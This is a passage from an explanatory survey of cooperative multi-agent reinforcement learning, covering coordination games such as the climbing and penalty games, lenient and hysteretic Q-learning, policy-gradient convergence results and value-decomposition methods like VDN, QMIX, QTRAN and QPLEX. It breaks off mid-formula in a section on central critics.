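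The same models then worked on scientific reports. Four teams of two or three agents took turns on each project, with different roles and a shared budget. They analysed data about animal populations, faulty sensors, medical biomarkers or natural resources, built models and wrote up their findings. The researchers had generated the data, so they could check each report against the correct answers.

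A bad report could come from agents who cannot do the analysis, or from capable agents who use up the budget or fail to build on one another's work. Kumar and colleagues tried to separate these causes by controlling for general ability. Models that had chosen higher effort in coordination games still produced more accurate reports. Testing models on the games was also typically 67 times faster than testing them on the scientific task, and used 38 times fewer tokens.

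This is evidence that some models work together better than their individual skill would suggest. But the study compared different models, so it doesn't establish that training or prompting a model to choose higher effort in the game would improve its reports. The largest model tested has 70 billion parameters, and the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

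## Independent learners in the climbing and penalty games

An *independent learner* knows only which actions it has tried and what reward it received each time. It treats its teammates as part of the environment. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) asked whether such learners find the best joint action when they all receive the same reward. Two of their games became standard tests. One is the climbing game, which *QSIM* (2026) still uses with the actions relabelled.

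| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team optimum is (a, a), but the team loses 30 if one agent plays a and the other plays b. The pair (b, b) is also a Nash equilibrium, but it is worth only 7. The pair (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 could switch to b and raise the payoff from 5 to 6.

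The other is the penalty game, in which k is zero or negative.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

In the penalty game, (a, a) and (c, c) are equally good, but the team receives the penalty if one agent plays a and the other plays c. The safe equilibrium (b, b) yields only 2.

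### Why the safe action looks best

Claus and Boutilier used a simple form of *Q-learning*, in which a learner keeps a value Q(x) for each action x. When it plays x and receives a reward r, it makes the update

Q(x) ← Q(x) + α(r − Q(x)),

where α is a small learning rate. Q(x) therefore follows the average reward that x has recently earned. The learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(x)/T). The temperature T starts high, which makes the choice almost random, and then falls until the learner nearly always takes the action with the highest value.

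Early in training, each learner therefore has a teammate who acts almost at random. In the climbing game, the average payoffs against such a teammate are:

| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| b | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| c | 1.67 | 3.67 |

Both learners start playing c more often, although (c, c) is worth less than half as much as (a, a). If agent 2 divides its other choices evenly between b and c, agent 1 does better with a than with c only if agent 2 plays a more than 61% of the time.

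This is an example of *relative overgeneralization*. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, say this occurs when agents prefer a worse equilibrium because each agent's action in it does better against arbitrary actions by teammates. It can occur without large penalties. In one of their examples, (a, a) pays 10, a mismatch involving a pays 0, and the four outcomes without a pay 5, 6, 6 and 7. Against a teammate who acts at random, a averages 3.33 and c averages 4.33, so learners that rely on averages tend towards (c, c) and earn 7.

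Wei and Luke note that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. With two agents and two actions, suppose the matches pay A and B, with A larger, and the mismatches pay C when only agent 1 plays the better equilibrium's action and D when only agent 2 does. Averages favour the worse equilibrium's action for agent 1 only if A + C < B + D, and for agent 2 only if A + D < B + C. Adding these inequalities gives 2A < 2B, which contradicts A being larger, so averages can mislead at most one agent.

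In Claus and Boutilier's runs of the climbing game, the learners first settled on (c, c), which yielded 5. As exploration continued, agent 1 learned that b yielded 6 when agent 2 played c, as it mostly did, and switched to b. Agent 2 then learned that b yielded 7 and switched too. The move from (c, c) to (b, b) took about 2,500 rounds, and the agents stayed there.

In the penalty game, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 against a random teammate, while b averages 2/3, so the safe action, b, looks best when k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that learners reached one of the good equilibria less often as the penalty grew, and that at k = −100 they were virtually certain to end at (b, b).

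Later experiments showed how much this depends on the cooling schedule. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat ran ordinary Q-learners for 3,000 rounds with k = −100 and a starting temperature of 5,000. When the temperature fell by 10% a round, the learners never found an optimum. When it fell by 0.3% a round, they found one 97% of the time. At 0.2%, the success rate dropped to 73%, probably because the temperature was still about 12 when the run ended. In the climbing game, the best schedule that Matignon and colleagues found succeeded only 16% of the time.

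Seeing the teammate's actions helped less than one might expect. Claus and Boutilier also tested *joint-action learners*, which keep a value for every joint action and estimate how often the teammate plays each of its own. These learners learn that (a, a) yields 11, but they still rate action a by its average payoff against the teammate's past behaviour, so they run into the same problems. Claus and Boutilier conclude that, if exploration dies out slowly enough, both kinds of learner almost surely settle at an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

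Another method, rating each action by the best payoff it could bring, did badly in the penalty game because a and c then get the same rating and the agents may choose different ones. When that payoff was multiplied by the estimated chance that the teammate would play the matching action, the learners reached an optimum every time. An independent learner cannot make this estimate because it doesn't observe its teammate's actions.

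### Learning mainly from good rewards

An independent learner can, however, ignore bad rewards on the assumption that a teammate's exploration caused them. In 2000, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed an optimistic method called *distributed Q-learning*, which uses the update

Q(x) ← max(Q(x), r).

Each action's value becomes the highest reward that action has earned. In the climbing game, agent 1's values become 11, 7 and 5, and agent 2's become 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. The values can never fall, so they must start no higher than the lowest possible payoff.

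In the penalty game, a and c both reach a value of 10. To break the tie, each agent keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher value. If the agents play (a, a) before (c, c), both agents' values for a rise to 10 in the same round, and both adopt a. Neither switches when its value for c later reaches 10. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this method finds an optimal joint policy when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

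*Hysteretic Q-learning*, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is less extreme. It uses the ordinary update with rate α when the reward is at least as high as the current value, and with a smaller rate β when the reward is lower. Suppose α is ten times β, both are small, and the teammate acts at random. Action a then earns agent 1 a reward of 11, −30 or 0 with equal probability, and its value settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

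10(11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + Q,

which gives Q = 6.7. The same calculation gives agent 1 values of 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, and gives agent 2 values of 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4 for its three actions. Both agents now rank a first. For this to happen, α must be more than seven times β.

### Why noise misleads optimists

In 2002, Spiros Kapetanakis and Daniel Kudenko made the climbing game harder by changing the reward for (b, b) to 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward is still 7, but an optimistic learner values b by its highest reward, 14, and so prefers b to a.

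Noise also limits how optimistic a hysteretic learner can be. Against a random teammate, agent 1 ranks a above b in this version only if α is less than about 14 times β. Both agents therefore rank a first only if α/β lies between 7 and 14. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't calculate that range.

*Lenient learning* starts out optimistic and becomes less so with experience. In Wei and Luke's version, every action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the learner uses the action. The learner always makes the ordinary update if the reward is at least as high as the current value. If the reward is lower, it makes the update only with probability

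1 − exp(−1/(θT)),

where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. When θ = 1, the learner takes account of about 2% of low rewards at first, and about 95% after it has used the action 1,000 times. By then the teammate is exploring less, so a low reward is better evidence about the action itself.

Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on three versions of the climbing game. The table shows how often the learners ended at the best joint action.

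| Method | No noise | Only (b, b) is noisy | Every payoff is noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient | 100% | 99% | 90% |

They tuned every method separately for each game. For lenient learning, they lowered θ from 10 million in the game without noise to 10 in the noisiest, so some of its success comes from setting roughly the right leniency for each game.

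Exploration can also lead agents away from a good joint policy after they have found it. In one of Wei and Luke's runs, both lenient learners rated a highest after about 2,000 rounds, but further exploration lowered its estimated value and they ended at (c, c). Wei and Luke's algorithm stops exploring abruptly once the average temperature falls below 2. They added this cutoff to keep numbers from growing too large for the computer, but found that it usually makes such losses rarer too.

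Matignon and colleagues developed another method, *recursive FMQ*, which estimates F, the fraction of the time that an action earns its highest known reward. It rates the action at F times the highest reward plus 1 − F times the average reward. If both agents play b and (b, b) yields 14 or 0, F is about 1/2 and the rating is about 10.5. If both play a, every reward is 11, so the rating is 11. The method succeeded every time when only (b, b) was noisy, and 58% of the time when every payoff was noisy.

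Exploration creates more noise as the number of agents grows. If each of five agents explores 10% of the time, at least one explores in 41% of rounds. In Matignon and colleagues' runs of a noisy penalty game with four agents, ordinary Q-learning found an optimum 6% of the time, hysteretic learning 14% and recursive FMQ 92%.

The same difficulties appear in tasks with many states. In one test, two predators chase a prey that moves at random. They earn 10 for a capture and lose 50 if one attacks without the other's support or if they collide. After training, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps, while optimistic learners made about 25. The optimistic learners also incurred nearly twice as many penalties.

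### Log-linear learning and its waiting times

Log-linear learning, which the opening section applied to the 2-1-0 game, does not require specifying which rewards to ignore. As *Robust Stochastic Stability in Dynamic and Reactive Environments* (2021) describes it, a randomly chosen agent revises its action at each step while the others repeat theirs. The agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where the payoff is what that option would earn given the others' current actions. An independent learner does not know these payoffs, since it observes only the reward for the action it took.

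In a common-payoff game, the long-run frequency of each joint action is proportional to exp(payoff/T). To see why, take two joint actions X and Y that differ only in one agent's action. When that agent revises, it moves the team from X to Y with probability exp(u(Y)/T)/Z, and from Y to X with probability exp(u(X)/T)/Z. Here u is the shared payoff, and Z is the sum of exp(u/T) over the agent's options, which is the same in both cases. If the team is at each joint action with frequency proportional to exp(u/T), moves from X to Y and from Y to X are equally common, because both are proportional to

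exp(u(X)/T) × exp(u(Y)/T) / Z.

The frequencies therefore stay the same. The agents can get from any joint action to any other, so no other set of long-run frequencies is possible. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) points out that these frequencies form the Gibbs measure, and that physicists call this random process Glauber dynamics.

In the climbing game at T = 1, the weight of (a, a) is exp(11), or about 59,874. The weights of (b, b), (b, c) and (c, c) are about 1,097, 403 and 148. Each outcome worth 0 has a weight of 1, and the outcomes worth −30 have weights close to 0. The agents therefore play (a, a) about 97% of the time in the long run.

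A lower temperature raises this share, but makes it much harder to leave (b, b).

| Temperature | Long-run share of (a, a) | Average number of revisions to get from (b, b) to (a, a) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150 |
| 1 | 97.3% | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 99.96% | 2.8 million |

The agents can avoid the −30 outcomes by moving through (b, c) and (c, c), but they must still pass through an outcome worth 0 to reach (a, a). The chance that they take this step falls exponentially as the temperature drops. A designer must therefore choose between a team that often makes mistakes and one that may take a very long time to find the optimum.

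Lawrence Blume derived the long-run frequencies in 1993, but most later work did not bound how long the agents take to approach them. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) proves a bound for general potential games, without the additional assumptions about the game that earlier bounds required.

### What independent policy gradients guarantee

Many current methods directly adjust the probabilities in each agent's policy, as the gradient learners in the 2-1-0 game do. Researchers analyse these methods in *Markov potential games*, which extend potential games to several steps and changing states and include tasks with a fully shared reward.

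*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that independent gradient learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, even when they estimate their gradients from finitely many samples. "Global" here means that they converge from any starting point, not that they reach the global optimum. The paper suggests studying how far the worst equilibrium in Markov potential games can fall short of the optimum.

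Later papers gave faster methods. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gave a method that gets within ε of an equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², with no explicit dependence on the number of states. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of steps to one proportional to 1/ε under some technical assumptions, so ten times the precision takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred.

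Sun and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, which corrects for ordinary gradient steps becoming very small when a policy is nearly certain. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) had already proved that this method converges to an equilibrium and found it faster than the ordinary gradient in two experiments. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) gives a practical reason for studying such methods: the learners can all update at once, whereas agents who take turns best-responding need someone to schedule their moves.

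None of these results rules out a bad equilibrium. In the 2-1-0 game, learners who start near (b, b) still end there, and a faster method only reduces the time they take to reach it.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) adds an optimistic update to a policy-gradient method, which then reaches the best outcome in both the climbing and penalty games. All four methods in the paper's comparison reached the best outcome in the penalty game with k = 0. For penalties from −25 to −100, the other three scored a fifth as much as the optimistic one, the same ratio as between the game's payoffs of 2 and 10.

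### When a sample points the wrong way

Learners can also fail when the true gradient points towards the optimum. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which both agents earn 12 if both play A and 2 if both play B. If they differ, the one playing A earns 0 and the one playing B earns 6. When both choose at random, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both should move towards A.

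Suppose the agents play four times, and agent 1 happens to play A, B, A, B while agent 2 plays B, A, B, A. Each has tried both actions twice, in the proportions its policy specifies. But they have never chosen the same action, so A has earned 0 every time and B has earned 6, and both learners move towards B. Corrado and Hanna call this *joint sampling error*, because the combinations of actions are unrepresentative even though each agent's own sample matches its policy perfectly.

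Such errors are common in small samples. In the 2-1-0 game, suppose two learners play each action half the time and estimate the gradient from the raw payoffs of four rounds. They move towards b whenever they have seen (b, b) more than twice as often as (a, a). This happens 27% of the time, even though the true gradient favours a.

Correcting each agent's sample separately can make the problem worse. If each agent always plays the action it has tried too rarely, two agents who start with a mismatch will alternate between (A, B) and (B, A) forever. Corrado and Hanna's method, CoSER, instead has a central controller choose joint actions while the team collects data, favouring those the team has tried too rarely. The agents still update their own policies and later act alone.

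In tests with 100 runs per method, CoSER raised the success rate over ordinary sampling by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a task where two agents push a boulder and 10 in a food-gathering task. Correcting the agents separately lowered the success rate by 20 points in the grid world. Corrado and Hanna had rescaled the rewards in some games so that the initial gradient favoured cooperation, so these results concern sampling error alone. With the original climbing payoffs, the initial gradient would favour c even without sampling error. The controller also has to handle every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

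### Partial observation and a bonus for random play

The convergence theorems for policy gradients assume that the agents can see the state. If they can't, learners may stop at a point that is not even an equilibrium, as in the hidden-state example from Zhang and colleagues in the opening section. When the agent in that example chooses "left" and "right" equally often, "left" is better than average by 1/3 at the left end and worse by 1/3 at the right end. The agent can't tell these states apart and visits them equally often, so the two effects cancel and the gradient is zero.

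As with the absent-minded driver, a zero gradient means only that the agent cannot gain by changing its action on one occasion. In a Nash equilibrium, it also cannot gain by changing its policy on every occasion.

Zhang and colleagues also show that the trap in the 2-1-0 game can appear in tasks with several states. In their example, each of two agents can stay in a safe state for a reward of 1 per step or move to a waiting state that gives no reward. If both are waiting, they will probably move on to a state with a reward of 10. The team averages 6.18 per step if both always try to move on and 1.87 if both always choose the safe action. But when both rarely leave the safe state, an agent that leaves usually waits alone, so gradient learners that start near the worse policy converge to it.

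Their remedy adds a reward for *entropy*, a measure of how random a policy is. In the 2-1-0 game, where the agents play a with probabilities p and q, the learners would maximise

J(p, q) + w(H(p) + H(q)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A large enough weight w makes this objective concave, so it has only one peak. Zhang and colleagues prove that their learners then approach the optimum of the altered objective, up to sampling and approximation errors, if every action keeps some minimum probability. The optimum is the best among policies that separate agents can follow, so a central controller might do better.

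In the 2-1-0 game, the objective is concave everywhere if the weight w is at least 0.75. At w = 0.75, the objective peaks where both agents play a with probability 0.909. They then mismatch in 17% of rounds and earn 1.66 on average, a sixth less than the team optimum of 2.

Full concavity isn't necessary in this game, because the false peak near b disappears once w exceeds about 0.32. At w = 0.33, the agents play action a 99.8% of the time and earn 1.99. If the designer then gradually reduces the bonus to zero, the peak moves to (a, a) and the loss disappears.

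The climbing game is much less favourable. Its payoffs differ so widely that the objective is concave everywhere only if w is at least 19.5. At w = 20, the agents choose so randomly that they average about −1.6, which is worse than always playing c. Gradually withdrawing the bonus would not lead them to the best outcome either. While the bonus is strong, both agents play c most often because it is the safest reply to a nearly random teammate. As the bonus shrinks, agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team ends at (b, b), as Claus and Boutilier's learners did.

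## Value decomposition: building a team value from individual values

In the climbing game, each agent learned alone from rewards that depended on what its teammate was doing. Designers can often avoid this during training, for example by running all the agents in a simulator where one program has access to everything. *Centralized training with decentralized execution* uses all the agents' information during learning, but produces policies that each agent can follow using only its own observations.

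The training program could try to learn a value for every joint action, but ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. *Value decomposition* avoids this by giving each agent i a network that assigns a value Qᵢ to each of its own actions. The training program combines these values into Q_tot, an estimate of what the team will earn, and adjusts the networks until Q_tot matches the rewards as closely as possible. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that after training, each agent keeps its own network and can act by picking the action with the highest value.

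This works only if the agents' separate best choices make up the best joint choice. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call this the *Individual-Global-Max* condition:

if each action xᵢ maximises Qᵢ, then (x₁, …, xₙ) maximises Q_tot.

The condition also reduces the computation needed for training. In tasks with several steps, the training program repeatedly needs the value of the best joint action at the next step. With ten agents that have ten actions each, it can find that action by checking 100 individual values instead of ten billion joint ones. But the condition applies to the learned Q_tot, not the true payoffs, so agents can meet it perfectly and still choose badly if Q_tot is wrong.

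### Sums and increasing functions

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, which adds the agents' individual values. A sum is highest when every term is highest, so the condition always holds. VDN did much better than agents that learned separately from the team's reward, which in a large team mostly reflects other agents' actions. However, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that none of the individual values estimates an expected payoff by itself.

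*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with any function f that never falls when one agent's value rises. A *mixing network* computes f, and a second network sets its weights according to the state of the task. As *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, the condition still holds because

max f(Q₁, …, Qₙ) = f(max Q₁, …, max Qₙ).

If the true payoffs have this form, each agent has an action that is at least as good as any other whatever its teammates do, so coordination is fairly easy. *ACPO* (2026) gives a two-action game of this kind in which agents that update their policies independently can also reach the optimum. Coordination is harder when an agent's best action depends on what the others do.

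### The 8, −12, 0 game

Son and colleagues tested VDN and QMIX on this game:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team optimum is (a, a). The four outcomes worth 0 are also Nash equilibria, because if only one agent switches to action a, the payoff falls to −12.

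Suppose the agents explore uniformly, so that all nine outcomes are equally common. Action a then averages −5.33 for each agent, b and c average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. The sum with the smallest squared error gives each outcome the average for agent 1's action, plus the average for agent 2's action, minus the overall average:

- both play a: −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22
- one plays a: −5.33 − 4 + 4.44 = −4.89
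- neither plays a: −4 − 4 + 4.44 = −3.56

The highest estimate, −3.56, is for joint actions in which neither agent chooses a, so the agents earn 0 instead of 8. When Son and colleagues trained VDN on the game, one agent chose c and the other chose b.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) derived the general formula in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. When n agents explore independently, the best-fitting sum assigns each agent's action its average payoff minus (n − 1)/n times the overall average. The subtracted term is the same for all of an agent's actions, so VDN ranks them exactly as an independent learner that averages its rewards would. VDN is therefore also prone to relative overgeneralization. In this game, an agent trained with VDN ranks action a first only if its teammate plays a more than 37.5% of the time.

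*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) finds a similar problem in maintenance. Suppose two agents each control one pump, and either pump is enough to keep a plant running. A repair costs 1, and the plant loses 10 if neither pump is repaired, so it is best to repair only one. But if the other agent acts at random, the team's average cost is 1.5 when an agent repairs its pump and 5.5 when it does nothing. Agents trained with VDN therefore both repair their pumps. The paper shows that they also do this when the plant needs both pumps, where it is the right choice.

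### Why an increasing function is not enough

If the team value is an increasing function of the individual values, an agent's ranking of its own actions cannot depend on what its teammates do. But in the 8, −12, 0 game, action a is better than b if the teammate plays a, and worse otherwise. No increasing function can represent these payoffs exactly, so QMIX can only approximate them. The table compares two possible approximations with the best sum.

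| | True payoff | Best sum | Increasing, a ranked lowest | Increasing, a ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play a | 8 | −6.22 | −8 | 8 |
| One plays a | −12 | −4.89 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither plays a | 0 | −3.56 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

Son and colleagues trained QMIX for 20,000 steps with uniform exploration. Its learned values ended very close to the third column of numbers, so its agents avoided action a.

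This was not the best increasing fit, since ranking a highest gives a smaller error. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the game as one where even the best fit favours the wrong action, but the fit it prints, with −12 wherever an agent plays a and 0 elsewhere, has an error of 400, which is not the smallest possible. QMIX could have represented a preference for (a, a), but training failed to find it, probably because the agents' values first follow the average payoffs, which rank a lowest, and small changes to the resulting fit do not improve it.

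The two fits are also close. If both agents play action a less than about 31.6% of the time, rather than a third of the time, the better fit ranks a lowest. Agents that play safe therefore collect data that favour a model under which they keep playing safe.

In other games, the best increasing fit fails to rank the optimal joint action first, even under uniform exploration. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the payoff of (b, b) to 3 and that of (c, c) to 5. The best increasing fit then ranks (c, c) first, with a total error of 326, while the best one that ranks (a, a) first has an error of 410.

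### Richer models and different weights

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried to remove these limits in several ways. QTRAN trains a separate, unrestricted network to learn the true joint payoffs. It then fits individual values whose sum equals the true payoff for the joint action the agents favour and is at least as high as the true payoff for every other joint action.

Any individual values that meet these requirements lead the agents to the optimum. The joint action the agents choose has the highest sum, and its true payoff equals that sum. Every other joint action has a true payoff no higher than its own sum, so none can beat the chosen one. In the 8, −12, 0 game, Son and colleagues' trained values added up to 8.00 at (a, a) and at most 6.13 elsewhere, so the agents chose correctly.

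In practice, QTRAN only penalises departures from the requirements, so training may not satisfy them. Son and colleagues tested a predator-prey task that rewarded joint captures and penalised a predator for catching prey alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. Under the largest penalty, the basic version of QTRAN never got a positive reward either, though a stricter version kept improving.

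*QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) builds the consistency condition into the network. It starts from the value of the best joint action and subtracts a penalty for each agent that departs from its favourite action. The size of each penalty can depend on the whole joint action. In the 8, −12, 0 game, QPLEX can reproduce every payoff exactly by starting at 8 and subtracting 20 if only one agent departs from a, or 4 for each agent if both do. QPLEX can represent any team value that satisfies the consistency condition.

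Weighted QMIX keeps the increasing function but gives more weight to errors on promising joint actions. In Tao and colleagues' game with the extra payoffs of 3 and 5, suppose errors on every outcome except (a, a) get half the weight. The best increasing fit then gives 8 to (a, a) and −5 to everything else, so the agents choose the optimum. Nobody knows the best joint action in advance, so the practical versions give full weight to errors on joint actions that seem better than the current choice, or on those whose value the fit underestimates.

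Rashid and colleagues prove that, with a small enough weight on the other joint actions, the best fit gives its highest value to the true optimum. Tao and colleagues nevertheless found a game in which the agents do not stay at the optimum under any weight. The two results are compatible because joint actions can tie, as a smaller game shows:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 4 | 0 |
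| **Agent 1 plays b** | 3 | 3 |

Suppose (a, a) has full weight and the other three outcomes share some smaller weight. If the model ranks a first for agent 1, it must assign (a, b) at least as high a value as (b, b), so it sets both to 1.5. If it ranks b first, it only has to raise (b, a) from 3 to just under 4, which is a smaller error whatever the weight. The pairs (a, a) and (b, a) then tie for the highest team value. But agent 1's own network ranks b first, so agent 1 plays b and the team earns 3.

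### Representing the optimum without finding it

Rashid and colleagues tested several methods on a task with eight predators and a penalty of 2 for attacking prey alone. Both versions of weighted QMIX solved it faster than QTRAN. QMIX and QPLEX failed, even though QPLEX can represent the right values. Weighted QMIX also had failures in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit. On one map, it won no battles until the researchers redesigned the additional network it needs. Before that, only the original QMIX with extra exploration won any.

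Convergence proofs for this family rely on assumptions that remove much of the difficulty. In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang and colleagues prove that learning reaches the optimum if the model can represent every consistent team value. Their proof assumes that each agent's observation reveals the state and that every round of training finds the best possible fit. They also show that when the team value is a sum of individual values, the estimates can grow without limit, although collecting data with the current policies helps stabilise them near the optimum.

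Tao and colleagues explain why training can stop at a joint action other than the optimum. The joint action the agents favour affects which data they collect and, in some methods, the weights or the form of the model. Refitting the model may change that choice, which then changes the next fit. A joint action is a *stable point* if agents that favour it can still favour it after refitting. QPLEX can have several inferior stable points, so its outcome depends on where training starts. For ResQ, a 2022 method that adds a correction to an increasing function, the optimum is the only stable point. However, some equally good fits favour another action, so the agents can find the optimum and then lose it.

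### Removing inferior choices in rounds

Tao and colleagues' method, multi-round value factorization, is designed to make inferior joint actions unstable one after another. Each round fits an increasing function to the improvement over the joint action chosen in the previous round, and counts anything worse as zero.

In the game with payoffs of 8, 5 and 3, agents using QMIX first choose (c, c), worth 5. In the second round, (a, a) has a target of 8 − 5 = 3 and every other outcome has a target of 0. An increasing function can represent these targets exactly, so the agents switch to (a, a). A third round brings no improvement, so they keep (a, a).

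Under idealised fitting and with little enough exploration, the agents provably choose a strictly better option each round until they reach the optimum. The result requires accurate estimates of the joint payoffs, and the number of rounds could be large.

The method also relaxes the requirement of decentralized execution, because each agent needs to know the joint choice from the previous round and the agents need a joint value estimate to decide when to stop. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this can be seen as several rounds of communication before the team acts. Teams that cannot communicate while acting generally could not use the method in this form.

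The new method was tested on randomly generated games in which only a few joint actions had positive payoffs and one agent's mistake could greatly reduce the team's payoff. With three agents and five actions, 5 of the 125 joint actions were good. The new method always found the best one, while QMIX earned close to the smallest positive payoff. With five agents and five actions, the new method usually found the best joint action, and the older methods rarely earned a positive payoff. With five agents and eight actions, only 8 of 32,768 joint actions were good. The new method often missed them too, though it still did better than the others.

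In a task with eight predators, all the methods did well when lone attacks carried no penalty. With a penalty of 5, the older methods learned to avoid attacking and earned about 0, while multi-round factorization still captured prey. In StarCraft, multi-round factorization was the best method or close to the best on six maps, while QMIX was on three. Tao and colleagues note that StarCraft suits increasing functions because one agent's action at a single step usually has little effect on the battle.

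### Dropping the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, removed the requirement that QMIX's mixing function be increasing. Without it, the agents' separate choices are no longer guaranteed to maximise Q_tot, but the researchers argue that learning corrects the mismatch by itself if each agent mostly takes the action with its highest individual value.

They tried the method on two matrix games. The first was the 8, −12, 0 game with the 8 increased to 12. In the second, (a, a) was worth 12, any outcome in which an agent played c was worth 10, and the rest were worth 0. Their method learned all the payoffs correctly in both games, and its agents chose (a, a). Agents trained with ordinary QMIX chose outcomes worth 0 in the first game and 10 in the second.

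Hu and colleagues also offer a flawed proof that training cannot settle on a model that fits the payoffs perfectly but leads the agents to the wrong joint action. They argue that such a model is a saddle point, where some small change would reduce the error. But a perfect fit has a squared error of zero, so no change can reduce it. The proof also assumes that one agent could raise the payoff by switching actions alone, which is false at (b, b) in the first game. The matrix results are encouraging, but the theorem does not show that the method will succeed in other games.

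In larger tests, their agents outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs of each. In these tests, the method also rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar states and changed the learning target, so the improvement may not come from the unrestricted mixing function alone.

### Learning from the best joint actions

The *multi-agent cross-entropy method* (Wang, Deng and Ren, *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition*, November 2025) changes how agents use the team value. For each situation in the stored data, it samples joint actions and scores them with a *critic*, a network that estimates the team's value. It then makes each agent more likely to repeat its part of the best-scoring joint actions and ignores the rest. In tasks with discrete actions, such as StarCraft, it samples ten joint actions and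 keeps the best two. The samples come from a second set of policies, which have a bonus for randomness so that the agents keep trying different actions.

Learning only from the best joint actions prevents a teammate's mistakes from making a good action look bad. Suppose the critic knew the true payoffs of the 8, −12, 0 game and the agents began by choosing at random. If they drew ten pairs of actions and kept the best two, (a, a) would make up about half of the pairs they kept. Each agent would therefore begin to choose action a more than a third of the time. The agents would tend to move towards (a, a) whenever they already chose action a more than about 20% of the time, whereas learners that rely on averages would have to choose it more than 37.5% of the time.

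However, the method's critic is an increasing function of individual values, as in QMIX. If the critic has learned to assign −8 to every outcome involving a and 0 to the others, the highest-scoring pairs will not contain a, and the agents will stop playing it. Wang and colleagues prove that their policies are at least as good as those from an ordinary centralized gradient method, as judged by the learned team values. This does not guarantee that the agents reach the team optimum.

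The researchers compared the method with six others on nine of the harder StarCraft maps. It matched the best two of these on one map and had the highest median win rate on the rest. It also scored higher than competing methods in predator-prey tasks with three, six and nine predators, where agents chose their movements from a continuous range. Replacing the increasing function with a sum gave similar results in the easier tasks but clearly worse results in the harder ones.

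They ran each experiment only three times. The predator-prey tasks also gave a reward of 10 for a joint capture and a penalty of only 1 for a capture without support, so coordination mistakes reduced the reward much less than in the 8, −12, 0 game.

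## Central critics, updates in turn and joint policies

Value decomposition learns values and derives each agent's policy from them. The other main family of centralized training adjusts the policies directly. Each agent has an *actor*, a network that turns the agent's own observations into action probabilities, and a critic scores the agent's actions. A *central critic* can use everything in the simulator, including the hidden state and all the agents' observations and actions. The critic is needed only during training, so designers can discard it afterwards and run the actors without it.

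After agent i takes action x, the training program makes the update

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α × score × ∇ log πᵢ(x),

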